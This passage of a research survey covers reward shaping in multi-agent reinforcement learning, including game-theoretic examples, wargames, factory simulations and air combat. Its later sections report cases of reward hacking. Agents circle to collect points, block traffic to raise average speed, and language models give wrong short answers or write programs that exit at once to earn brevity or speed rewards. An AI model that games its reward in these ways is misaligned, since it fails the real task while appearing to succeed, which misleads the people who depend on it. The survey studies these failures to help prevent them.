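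Babes and colleagues checked all 16 deterministic strategies that use this one round of memory. They looked for strategies that are a best response to a copy of themselves after every possible previous round, including rounds the strategy would never produce. Only three passed: always defecting, cooperating until someone defects, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. Pavlov had by far the highest average payoff, so they used its expected return from each state as the potential.

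If we ignore random exploration, two Pavlov players who start from a matching round get 3 every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 with their discount factor of 0.9. After a mismatch, they both defect once and then return to cooperation, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The potential is therefore 30 after a match and 28 after a mismatch.

This small difference is enough to remove the immediate incentive to defect. Suppose both players have been cooperating. Without shaping, cooperating again immediately earns 3 and defecting earns 4. With shaping, cooperating earns 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0 and defecting earns 4 + 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −0.8. The player now has a reason to cooperate before it has experienced the long-term losses from defecting.

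Babes and colleagues paired this shaped learner with an ordinary Q-learner and, separately, with a player that always cooperates. They ran each pairing for 40,000 rounds, repeated each pairing 1,000 times, and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds. For comparison, they tested an unshaped learner, a player that always cooperates, and a tit-for-tat player, which copies its opponent's last move.

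| Player | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Against constant cooperation: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped Q-learner | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Shaped Q-learner | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |
| Always cooperates | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 3.000 |

Shaping hardly changed the median but improved the bad runs. The 25th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.25, while the 75th percentile fell slightly. Two unshaped learners often learn to cooperate, and shaping one of them makes failure less common. Shaping only one agent's reward was enough to change what both learned.

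The last column shows that the shaped agent kept its original goal. Against a player that always cooperates, the best response is to defect, and the shaped agent learned to do so as well as the unshaped one. Defecting always yields exactly 1 more than cooperating in the same round, so a plain bonus above 1 for each act of cooperation would instead make constant cooperation the best policy. Such an agent gets about 0.1 per round from a partner that learns to exploit it, as shown in the bottom row of the table.

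The result depended on the learning rates. The partner's rate (α = 0.02) was twice the shaped agent's (α = 0.01). Babes and colleagues warn that if the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to the partner instead of leading it, and the advantage disappears.

### Turning plans into potentials

The potentials so far came from researchers who had already solved the game. *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Devlin and Kudenko, uses a planning program instead. The program produces a sequence of high-level steps, such as "move to room A" and "take flag A", and the potential rises with each step an agent completes. If the agent leaves the plan, it keeps the potential of the last step it reached. The agent still has to learn the individual moves.

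They tested this on two agents that had to collect six flags from a seven-room building and then reach an exit. Each agent saw only its own position and the flags it had picked up. Once both reached the exit, each received a reward of 100 for every flag the pair had collected, with a discount factor of 0.99 to encourage short routes. They ran each experiment 30 times.

The joint plan assigned two flags to agent 1 and the other four to agent 2, and pairs trained with it consistently learned to collect all six. With individual plans, the program planned for each agent as if it were alone, so both agents set out to take every flag. These pairs did significantly better than pairs trained without shaping but significantly worse than pairs with a joint plan. Typically, agent 1 abandoned its plan and went straight to the exit while agent 2 collected all the flags.

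Both agents received the same reward for every flag, so Agent 1 lost nothing by leaving the work to its partner, but the team took longer to collect the flags. If the lone collector needs 50 more moves, discounting cuts the reward by about 40%, though designers who only count flags would see no difference. Replacing the discount with a penalty on every move did not significantly change the agents' behaviour.

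Devlin and Kudenko tried several ways to get agent 1 back to work:

- They made the reward competitive. Agent 1 began to collect flags, but both agents now left for the exit after two or three, because they couldn't rely on the next flag still being there. The pair no longer collected all six, and even pairs with a joint plan got worse.
- They started every estimate at 600, the highest possible reward, so that the agents explored more. Pairs with individual plans sometimes learned to divide the work properly, but they took longer to learn and still fell short of pairs with a joint plan.
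- They shortened the individual plans so that fewer flags appeared in both. Learning became faster, and when the estimates started at zero, the final result improved too. Drawing up such plans, however, requires some of the coordination that individual plans were meant to avoid.

Changing the reward to fix one agent's behaviour therefore damaged the mission, while changing the hints or the exploration helped. However, exploring by using high starting estimates scaled poorly. With 12 flags, training took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

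Adding a third agent to the version with 12 flags made every group's results more variable. Agents without shaping did significantly worse, as did agents whose potential counted the flags they had picked up. Agents with individual plans performed about as well as before, because the third agent started in the middle of the building and took the flags that the other two had been competing for. Conflicting hints can therefore do less harm in a larger team if the agents' starting positions divide the work naturally.

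### Changing the hint when a partner matters

In many missions, agents get in each other's way only occasionally, for example at a narrow entrance. De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues, in *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems*, gave agents one potential for working alone and another for coordinating. Their learning algorithm starts by ignoring the partner. In each position, it records the returns that follow and tests whether they depend on where the partner is. If they do, the agent considers the partner's position there from then on.

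They tested this in two grids where both agents had to reach the same goal, and agent 1 had to arrive first. The wrong order halved the reward for arriving, from 20 to 10 in the small grid and from 600 to 300 in the larger one, which contained a tunnel. A collision cost 10, and one move in ten went astray. The individual potential drew each agent towards the goal. The coordinating potential kept drawing agent 1 to the goal but discouraged agent 2 from closing in on agent 1. The figures are averages over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes, from 20 runs:

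| | No shaping | Individual potential only | Both, depending on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid: steps per episode | 21.1 | 11.7 | 15.5 |
| Small grid: reward | 12.96 | 14.05 | 14.25 |
| Tunnel: steps per episode | 30.0 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| Tunnel: reward | 217.8 | 255.6 | 276.7 |
| Tunnel: collisions per episode | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The individual potential produced the fastest teams but not the highest rewards. In the tunnel, switching between potentials added 3.6 steps and raised the reward by 8%, which is consistent with a mission where agent 2 sometimes has to wait. In the small grid, the reward differed by only 0.2, and without a measure of how much the runs varied, the difference could be due to chance. The paper reports average rewards instead of how often the agents arrived in the right order, so the effect on that part of the mission is uncertain.

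When De Hauwere and colleagues used the coordinating potential alone, the agents never reached the goal. Agent 2 learned to get as far from agent 1 as it could, because it received hints about the order of arrival before it had discovered the goal. This resembles an inaction trap, although there was no penalty for acting, and the researchers describe the reward that caused it as preserving the game's equilibria.

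That description holds for each potential by itself, but the shaping rewards no longer cancel if the program switches potentials after an agent enters a state and before it leaves.

De Hauwere and colleagues also simulated three aircraft that had to pass a common point in a set order. With context-dependent shaping, the agents learned the order much sooner than without shaping. In a sample run, the three aircraft took six, seven and eight steps; an aircraft flying alone needed at least six. The agents checked one another's positions about twice per episode, compared with six times without shaping.

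### From small tables to large neural networks

These experiments provide little evidence about how a team gets its first win. In the coordination game, two agents that choose at random take the risk half the time and then match half the time, so they earn the top payoff in one episode out of four. The game tests which successful outcome the agents settle on. For a team that wins once in a million attempts, a potential that is poor at choosing between equilibria might still be valuable if it produces any wins at all.

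The agents also had time to visit each state of the coordination game thousands of times and correct each estimate separately. An agent in a large mission may never see exactly the same state twice, and its neural network can't correct one estimate without changing others. A table of six states can't show whether this makes a bad hint easier or harder to unlearn.

In large networks of agents, learning can also be slow, reach inferior equilibria or fail to settle at all, according to earlier work cited in *Combining Dynamic Reward Shaping and Action Shaping for Coordinating Multi-Agent Learning* by Zhu, Zhang and Lesser.

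## Experiments in simulated missions and strategy games

In a large simulated mission, researchers have to judge a shaping reward by what the trained agents do. The game's own score is a better check than the shaped reward, because shaping doesn't change how points are scored. Only the share of missions won measures the mission objective directly.

### Hints about progress

In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) tested reward shaping in a capture-the-flag game at the US Naval Research Laboratory. They trained one simulated marine robot to defend a flag against one scripted attacker. The mission reward was 50 times the game's own points. The defender received 100 for tagging the attacker before it grabbed the flag, 50 for tagging it on the way out, and −100 for leaving the field. The attacker either followed a fixed path (easy)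 or dodged the defender (hard).

The researchers added one hint that raised the reward as the defender got closer to the attacker and another that lowered it as the defender got closer to the edge of the field. The constants scaling these hints were all below 0.4 in the main experiments. The paper describes the hints as potential-based, but its formulas use the current distance instead of the change in distance, so the hints don't cancel over an episode.

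The hints shortened training against both attackers. The final score stayed about the same against the easy attacker but fell by about 20% against the hard one. Doubling the slope of the hints removed that loss, and scores reached their final level after about 400,000 training steps instead of 550,000. But the steeper slope made results worse against the easy attacker, so the best setting depended on the opponent.

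The two hints could also interfere with each other. Against the hard attacker, a defender with both hints scored lower than a defender with either one alone, because it chased the attacker out of bounds. Giving the boundary hint about twice the weight of the tagging hint fixed this.

The hints were most useful when the defender had to handle both attackers. When Kliem and Dasgupta picked the attacker at random for each training episode, the defender without shaping had not settled after 800,000 steps. The defender with both hints at double slope learned to play well against both attackers.

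A second set of runs used a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. The defender without shaping had its best evaluation after 400,000 steps. The defender with both hints had its best after 50,000 steps, with 11 tags and no flag grabs, but it didn't stay that good. At 150,000 steps, it let the attacker grab the flag seven times. Comparing the best evaluation from each run therefore overstates how reliably shaping helped. All these results are in game points, so they don't show how often the defender would have won.

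OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, used far more shaping. OpenAI described its reward in the 2019 paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A win added 5, a hero's death subtracted 1, and each unit of gold added 0.006. The agents also received rewards for experience, health and destroying enemy buildings. Before any corrections, about 830 gold was worth as much as winning the game.

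One correction made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own. If both teams gather gold at the same rate, neither gains from it, so they have no shared incentive to prolong the game. Each team is still rewarded for being richer than its opponent, which usually helps it win in Dota 2 but isn't the same as winning.

Another adjustment controlled how much of each reward the team shared. If ρᵢ is hero i's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

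rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

OpenAI called τ "team spirit" and raised it during training. If one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, then at τ = 0.2 that hero receives 0.84 and each teammate receives 0.04. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. A low τ early in training helps each agent learn which of its own actions earned reward, and a high τ later removes its incentive to take gold that a teammate could use better.

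OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in 2019, but that victory doesn't show how much the shaping contributed. OpenAI had reported a more direct comparison in a 2018 post about its earlier one-on-one agent. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than one trained with shaped rewards. It reached a rating of 70, roughly semi-professional level, while the best shaped agent reached 90. The ratings are calculated from match results, so they measure winning. But the unshaped run used much less hardware, which may account for some of the gap.

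Agents trained with shaped rewards have also won in air combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons course 5–0 and came second in a tournament of eight finalists. It switched between three separately trained policies. One of them could receive a reward of up to about 3 per step for a firing position and a penalty of up to 4 for flying too low.

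The altitude penalty fitted the mission, because a plane that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight. The policy that chose among the other three also had a reward close to the simulator's damage score. Pope and colleagues used shaping from the start because they expected sparse rewards to make learning impractical. Their wins therefore show that a heavily shaped agent can fight well, but not how much of its success came from the shaping.

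### Prices on missiles, time and energy

*Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015) compared three rewards by the share of fights won. In the study, done at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, two learning jets fought one scripted jet. Each learning jet chose from handwritten rules, such as when to turn or fire, and training adjusted the probability of using each rule.

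The plain reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second reward put three quarters of its weight on winning and split the rest equally between the length of the fight and the use of missiles. The jets had eight missiles between them, and each extra missile fired in a victory reduced their reward by less than 0.02. In a defeat, the missile term rewarded the jets for firing more, so a losing team had no reason to hold its fire, which helps avoid the inaction trap.

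Even so, a loss could score up to 0.25 and a win as little as 0.75, so the added terms can outweigh a difference of up to 33 percentage points in the chance of winning. As the paper describes it, the time term also increased with the length of the fight, so it may have encouraged delay.

The third reward used the probability that each missile would hit, which fell steadily with the distance it flew. A missile that flew 20 kilometres had a 75% chance, so it earned 0.75 whether it hit or not. If a second missile then flew 40 kilometres, it had a 50% chance and earned half of the remaining 0.25, or 0.125. The total, 0.875, is the chance that at least one missile would hit. Since the first team to score a hit won, this reward measured nearly the same thing as winning but depended less on luck.

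Toubman and colleagues trained the jets 150 times for each combination of reward and enemy tactic. The table shows the advantage of the hit-probability reward after performance stabilized. The last column was calculated by subtraction, assuming the figures are percentage points.

| Enemy tactic | Advantage over time and missile terms | Advantage over plain reward | Time and missile terms compared with plain reward |
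|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10.0 | 10.9 | +0.9 |
| Evading missiles | 18.1 | 15.0 | −3.1 |
| Firing from close range | 19.4 | 12.4 | −7.0 |
| A mixture of the three | 15.1 | 11.0 | −4.1 |

Adding the time and missile terms lowered the win rate against three of the four tactics, and by about three points on average across all four. The significance tests cover all three rewards together, so they don't establish whether this difference is reliable. The experiment also added both terms at once, so it can't separate their effects. The advantage of the hit-probability reward is much larger and appears against every tactic. This result suggests that designers can speed up learning by removing noise from the mission reward instead of adding other aims to it.

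Energy penalties had a more visible effect in the capture-the-flag game. In a separate test, Kliem and Dasgupta gave the defender a reward of 0.5 per step for staying still and 0.4 for repeating any other action, and subtracted 0.5 for changing speed or direction. Against the hard attacker, the energy-saving defender scored about 50% to 60% less than defenders trained with the other hints.

The size of the reward helps explain why. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which equals the reward for tagging an attacker that already has the flag and is half the reward for stopping the attacker earlier. The trained defender stood beside its flag, let the attacker grab it, and tagged the attacker as it left. It still did part of its job, but it gave up the more valuable early tags.

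Kliem and Dasgupta conclude that the energy term didn't significantly degrade performance, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of half the score. They add that a different setting made the defender move more, score higher and use more energy. For a real boat with a limited battery, saving energy might be worth some lost points.

### Passive play in a self-play wargame

The experiment closest to a test of action costs in a strategic mission is *MiniHedgemony*, a student project by Wang and Soatto for a Stanford course. It simplifies Hedgemony, a wargame that the RAND Corporation developed to help defence planners allocate limited resources. In the simplified version, an attacker and a defender choose actions at the same time for 20 turns, and neither sees the full situation. Each side is a single learner, so the game has opponents but no teammates.

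Wang and Soatto first trained both sides for 150 million steps against rule-based opponents. Each side then trained against saved earlier versions of the other. The basic reward followed the game's scoring rules. One variant also penalized unnecessary or expensive actions, and another, which they call loss aversion, penalized bad outcomes more heavily.

With the basic reward, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones. The attacker's Elo rating, a score calculated from match results, rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defender's rose from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. These ratings only compare players within one pool, so they don't measure how the agents would do against people. Wang and Soatto say the agents were not yet at human level.

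With the added penalties, the agents explored less, played passively and often ran out the clock. Later versions no longer reliably beat earlier ones, so the researchers judged an Elo comparison meaningless. They do not report the sizes of the penalties or the penalized agents' win rates. They also discuss the two variants largely together and illustrate the failure with the risk-averse one, so the effect of the action cost alone is uncertain.

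Their explanation is that Hedgemony already rewards caution, so the extra penalties rewarded it a second time. Self-play between equal opponents may add to the problem. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a timeout 0, and each side incurs 0.2 in action penalties during a fight. If both sides have an even chance of winning, the expected return for each is −0.2 from fighting and 0 from waiting. Waiting is better for both because their average result is the same as in a fight, but they avoid the penalties.

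Loss aversion gives both sides a similar reason to wait, even when actions carry no penalty. If a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2, an even fight has an expected return of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so both sides do better by letting time run out.

Changing the rewards for a win and a loss from 1 and −1 to 10 and −10 leaves the expected return of the even fight at −0.2, but it makes attacking a passive opponent more worthwhile. With the smaller rewards, an attack that ends in a win or a loss is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. With the larger ones, the threshold falls to 51%. Whether the agents then abandon passive play depends on whether they explore enough to discover such attacks.

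OpenAI's zero-sum correction would solve only part of this problem. If each side's penalty is added to its opponent's reward, an even fight returns −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, the same as a timeout, so the two sides no longer gain by both staying passive. But either side can still avoid its own 0.2 penalty by stopping first, because the amount added to its reward depends on what its opponent does.

Unstable training may also have contributed to the passive play. With an earlier version of the training program, training collapsed partway through and only partly recovered. The researchers fixed this by penalizing large departures from a saved policy. They give few details of the failed runs with action costs and loss aversion, so it is hard to tell how much the rewards and the training method each contributed to the failure.

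A battlefield simulation funded by the US Army produced similar avoidance. In *Learning Cohesive Behaviors Across Scales for Semi-Cooperative Agents*, Sawtell, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) gave two players ten squads each and rewarded them for occupying target locations. Players received a smaller final reward if they lost too many of their own units, but nothing extra for destroying enemy units. A smaller reward during the game encouraged squads to move towards their targets.

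The two players learned to avoid most fights. When one had only a tenth of the other's forces, they took turns at the target, and the weaker player sometimes claimed it when the stronger one mistimed its last move. In a second scenario with equal forces and several targets, one player usually took the main target and the other settled for secondary ones nearby. Sawtell and colleagues call these policies "conflict-avoidant" and attribute them to the one-sided treatment of losses.

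Sharing the ground could be a sensible solution rather than a failure, because the players had some targets in common and others of their own. The researchers didn't train players without the loss penalty or report win rates, so the study can't show whether the penalty stopped any player from winning. They found that players without the reward for moving towards targets failed to learn on the large map and either wandered or did nothing, so inactivity can also come from a lack of guidance.

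The bachelor's thesis *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ševčík, 2026) gives another reason not to equate restraint with failure. Ševčík trained two knights and two archers to survive waves of zombies under seven different rewards. The basic reward included 1 for killing a zombie and 3 for killing a boss. Another version added up to 0.025 per step for each living agent, depending on how many teammates were alive, and subtracted 2 from each survivor when a teammate died. Over a full 900-step episode, the survival bonus could reach 22.5 per agent, slightly more than the reward for killing 22 ordinary zombies.

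Across the seven rewards, the knights' survival and restraint were better predictors of how long the team lasted than how often it attacked. The agents couldn't succeed by hiding, because the game ended if a zombie reached the bottom of the screen. Even the basic reward produced coordinated play, which Ševčík attributes to the game itself, where only knights could break some zombies' shields. None of the seven rewards penalized each attack, so the thesis doesn't test an action penalty.

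### Rules of conduct as penalties

Designers use some penalties to specify how a team should complete its mission. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) studied this in a simulated factory where up to eight agents each carried an item between machines. Each item needed four processing tasks before the agent could take it to the exit. The agents had 50 steps to finish, and the researchers wanted them to follow several rules on the way.

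| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishing a task | 1.0 |
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Using the wrong machine | −0.2 |
| Leaving the marked paths | −0.1 |
| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
| Moving during an emergency stop | −1.0 |

Ritz and colleagues trained ten sets of networks for each setting. They counted rule violations and the steps the team needed to finish, so their measures didn't depend on the shaped reward. When they gave a reward of 5 for a completed item and nothing for individual tasks, the agents failed to learn. Rewarding each task instead gave good results throughout.

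The full set of ordinary penalties reduced violations for teams of four and eight agents, but slowed only the team of eight. One reason may be the penalties agents receive for mistakes while learning. An agent earns 4.0 for finishing all four tasks, and ten collisions cancel that out. Collisions are more likely when eight untrained agents share narrow paths.

The emergency stop conflicted directly with the mission, since agents could finish faster by ignoring it. When six agents faced all the penalties from the start, they learned to obey the rules but failed to finish within 50 steps. When the researchers introduced some of the penalties halfway through training, the agents learned to obey the rules and finish in time. The order in which a team learns the mission and its rules can therefore matter, even if the final reward is the same.

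However, some of the gradual method's improvement may have come from extra exploration. Besides delaying the penalties, the training program raised the rate of random exploration back to 25% and reset part of the learning algorithm at each change. The method worked less well with two algorithms that learn from a shared team reward. In the eight-agent factory, it brought independent learners close to the speed of a team without the rule penalties, but it disrupted learning with one of the shared-reward algorithms.

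Ritz and colleagues present their rewards as changes in potential. In most experiments, they used a discount of 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning, although they acknowledge that the proof requires the two to match. With a shaping discount of 1.0, finishing a task adds 1.0 and a collision subtracts 0.4, as plain rewards and penalties would.

The emergency experiment used 1.0 for both discounts and set the potential to zero at the end. Ritz and colleagues suggest that the mismatch in the other experiments made little practical difference, since this one also worked. But the emergency experiment also changed the number of agents and added a new rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the discount.

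A more basic problem with applying the proof is that SAT-MARL puts the task rewards into the potential as well, which leaves no separate mission reward to rank the policies. If the final potential is zero, a team that finishes and a team that stands still both get a total reward of zero. The agents still learned the task, perhaps because their networks responded to the immediate rewards and never fully learned the final deduction. Designers who want the proof's guarantee have to keep the reward for completing the mission outside the potential.

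### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in who learned, which terms the researchers added and how they measured success.

| Study | Learners | Main added terms | Trained without them? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubman and colleagues | Two jets on one team | Fight length and missile use | Yes | Fights won |
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 agent | One hero | Several rewards for progress | Yes | Rating from match results |
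| Kliem and Dasgupta | One defender | Distance hints, energy use | Yes | Game points and training time |
| Ritz and colleagues | Four to eight factory agents | Penalties for breaking rules | Yes | Steps to finish and violations |
| Wang and Soatto | Two opponents | Action cost or loss aversion | Yes | Timeouts; Elo only without the added terms |
| Sawtell and colleagues | Two opponents | Penalty for own losses | No | Where the squads went |
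| Pope and colleagues | One jet | Firing position, altitude and distance | No | Dogfights won |

The terms that helped usually rewarded a step the agents needed for the mission, such as approaching an attacker or finishing a factory task. Passive play appeared where the reward favoured standing still, penalised actions, or punished losses without a matching reward for success. This pattern fits the earlier calculations, but only the first two studies in the table compare shaped and unshaped agents by match results. In Dota 2, shaping was associated with much stronger play. In the air combat study, the time and missile terms lowered the average win rate slightly. Neither study tested an action penalty by itself.

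The choice of opponent can change the result, so a penalty that looks harmless against one opponent may be harmful against another. In the air combat study, the effect of the time and missile terms ranged from a small gain to a loss of seven points, depending on the enemy's tactic. Kliem and Dasgupta found that a defender trained against one of two attackers scored much lower against the other. Pope and colleagues trained a cautious shooter and an aggressive one, and the cautious one won more often against aggressive opponents than against defensive ones.

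Tuning also favours some rewards over others. Kliem and Dasgupta adjusted the slopes and weights of their hints when results were poor, while a plain reward has fewer settings to adjust. Wang and Soatto, by contrast, got the basic game working but had not yet stabilized training with the added penalties. Those versions failed, but a smaller penalty or a different training schedule might have worked.

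The number of training runs also varies widely between studies. Toubman and colleagues averaged results over 150 runs for each condition, and Ritz and colleagues averaged over ten. Averaging reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky run, but it doesn't make results from different games comparable, because there is no fixed way to convert a penalty of 0.2 for using the wrong machine into missiles or battlefield losses.

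None of these studies varies the size of an action penalty and reports the team's win rate at each size. Ritz and colleagues come closest with their penalty for using the wrong machine. With four agents, the penalty reduced mistakes but increased the number of steps needed to finish, and larger penalties slowed the team more. The equivalent experiment in a win-or-lose mission would train the same team with several penalty sizes, including zero, then count wins, losses and timeouts against opponents it had not met in training.

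## Failure reports: agents that pursued the shaping reward instead of the task

A failure report starts when someone notices a trained agent doing something odd and traces the behavior back to the reward that encouraged it. Most of the experiments so far instead tested whether a reward would help. The best-known failure reports involve a single agent, and simple arithmetic is enough to explain them.

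### A bicycle, a ball and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. According to their account, which Klassen quotes, the rider circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

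Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre of progress, with no penalty for retreat, and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. On each lap, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres farther away, so a lap earns 60. If the goal is a kilometre away, riding straight there earns 1,000 once. The circling agent passes that total on its 17th lap and can keep earning more. An equal penalty for retreat would cancel the gain from circling, as potential-based shaping does.

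Many retellings give a different cause. In Devlin's version, which also appears in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the agent was rewarded for staying balanced. That fault needs a different fix, because the agent collects a balancing bonus wherever it rides and penalizing retreat would not change that.

The same slides describe a robot soccer player that is supposed to score goals and gets an extra reward for reaching the ball. The rewards for touching the ball add up until they outweigh the reward for scoring. If a goal is worth 1 and a touch 0.05, for example, 20 touches are worth as much as a goal and are much easier to get. Shooting also sends the ball away, so when a shot misses, the agent misses out on its next few touches. Teammates can also collect rewards in a way that neither could alone. If each gets 0.05 for receiving a pass, two robots can stand near each other and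 earn a total of 0.1 for every pass and return pass.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post by Clark and Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to match their return. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

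A reward for finishing would have had to be large to prevent this. Suppose a loop gives a reward of b every 20 steps, the finish line is 300 steps away, and γ = 0.99. Looping forever is worth about 4.5b. A reward for finishing loses 95% of its value over 300 steps, so it would have to be about 92 times b to match that, ignoring any targets on the way.

### Telling reward hacking from other failures

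Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of hackable rewards in 2022, which Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, restate. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return on the reward used for training and J\*(π) its expected return on the true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ for which

J(π) < J(π′) and J\*(π) > J\*(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the training score but worsens the true result. For a shaped team, J is the shaped return and J\* is the probability of winning.

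This is a demanding standard. As before, plan A wins 90% of the time with 12 shots, and plan B wins 70% with 4. With a penalty of 0.01 per shot, plan A still has the higher return. But a team that follows plan A 78% of the time and otherwise does nothing wins 70.2% of its missions and fires 9.36 shots on average, so its shaped return is about 0.61. Plan B wins slightly less often but has a shaped return of 0.66, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. A smaller penalty doesn't fix this, because a team could follow plan A slightly less often, which would shrink its lead in wins over plan B while it still fired about five more shots.

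Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the possible policies include enough random mixtures, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition because it preserves the whole ranking.

If a pair of rewards is hackable, some change of policy could raise one and lower the other, but training won't necessarily go wrong. Li and colleagues use a narrower term, multi-reward hacking, for cases where the policy with the highest combined reward has a lower true reward than some alternative, so even a perfect learner would end up with the wrong policy.

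To help diagnose a team that wins too rarely, the designers can calculate the shaped return of a policy that wins more often, if they have one.

| Failure | Shaped return of the policy that wins more often | Example from earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning or too little exploration | Higher than the team's | Agents that stayed on safe squares, though the hidden path carried no penalty |
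| Poor equilibrium | Higher, but no agent gains by switching alone | Pairs that played safe for 9 when matching paid 10 |
| Reward hacking | Lower than the team's | Pairs that clashed for 35 when matching paid 25 |

By this test, the inaction trap can be either reward hacking or a learning failure, depending on the penalty per shot. At 0.20, doing nothing has the highest return, so the designers have to change the reward. At 0.01, plan A would return 0.78 and doing nothing returns 0, so better exploration could be enough.

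*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses another definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues (2025). The training reward must correlate with the true reward in the situations a reference policy encounters, but the two may differ completely elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on that reward achieves a lower true reward than the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy is a sensible rider who heads for the goal and never circles, a reward for progress looks well matched to arriving until an agent learns to collect it by riding in circles.

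Laidlaw's definition is easier to apply because it needs only one comparison, but it can fail to distinguish between the failures in the table. In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, pairs with the bad potential did worse than unshaped pairs. This could count as reward hacking if the unshaped pairs are the reference, even though the potential left the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse's definition excludes this case because the ranking did not change.

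### When better agents do worse

A reward that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four simulated environments, covering traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards. They varied how capable the agents were, for example by changing neural network size or training time.

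With five of the nine rewards, greater capability eventually lowered the true reward while the training reward rose. In four of those cases the change was abrupt, because the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour once they passed some level of capability.

In one traffic task, the agents controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the agents were trained to raise the average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, but a larger one learned to stop on the ramp and hold back the cars behind it, which kept motorway traffic moving fast.

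A made-up example shows why blocking the ramp can increase a reward based on average speed. Suppose there are 36 cars on the motorway and 4 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 40 travel at 50 km/h. If they are blocked, the 36 travel at 60 km/h and the other 4 stand still, which raises the average to 54 km/h even though those 4 cars never finish their trips.

These agents were small by current standards, and Pan and colleagues chose rewards they knew to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers make such mistakes. The experiment does show that success with a small network is weak evidence about a larger one. For a team with action costs, the equivalent danger is that stronger agents may find a plan the first agents were too weak to find, like plan C in the earlier calculation, which saved shots but won slightly less often.

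### Language models trained on several rewards

Reinforcement learning on language models is structured much like a win-or-lose mission. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, each action as adding a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward as typically zero until the response is complete. They note that this can give a weak learning signal, which is one reason designers add further rewards. Designers also reward qualities they want in their own right, such as short answers.

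Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, rewarding them for correct answers and one other property. In most runs that combined the two rewards conventionally, the model stopped solving the task and settled on a single trick. Models negated their answers to satisfy a check on the answer's sign, or wrote programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed.

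In one example, a model had to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The version trained only on correctness got the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. Another version also received a reward for staying under 200 tokens. It could have earned both rewards by trimming six tokens from that solution. Instead, it gave the wrong answer, 1, in eight tokens without showing any working.

The explanation is that one reward was much easier to get than the other. Li and colleagues analyse a model that can choose between two strategies, apart from producing something that earns nothing. A short guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability η. A worked solution earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ. In one of their simulations, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9:

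| Strategy | Correct | Short | Sum of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Worked solution | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

The sum is higher for the strategy that is usually wrong. The arithmetic is the same as with plans A and B, except that the second reward here is a bonus instead of a penalty.

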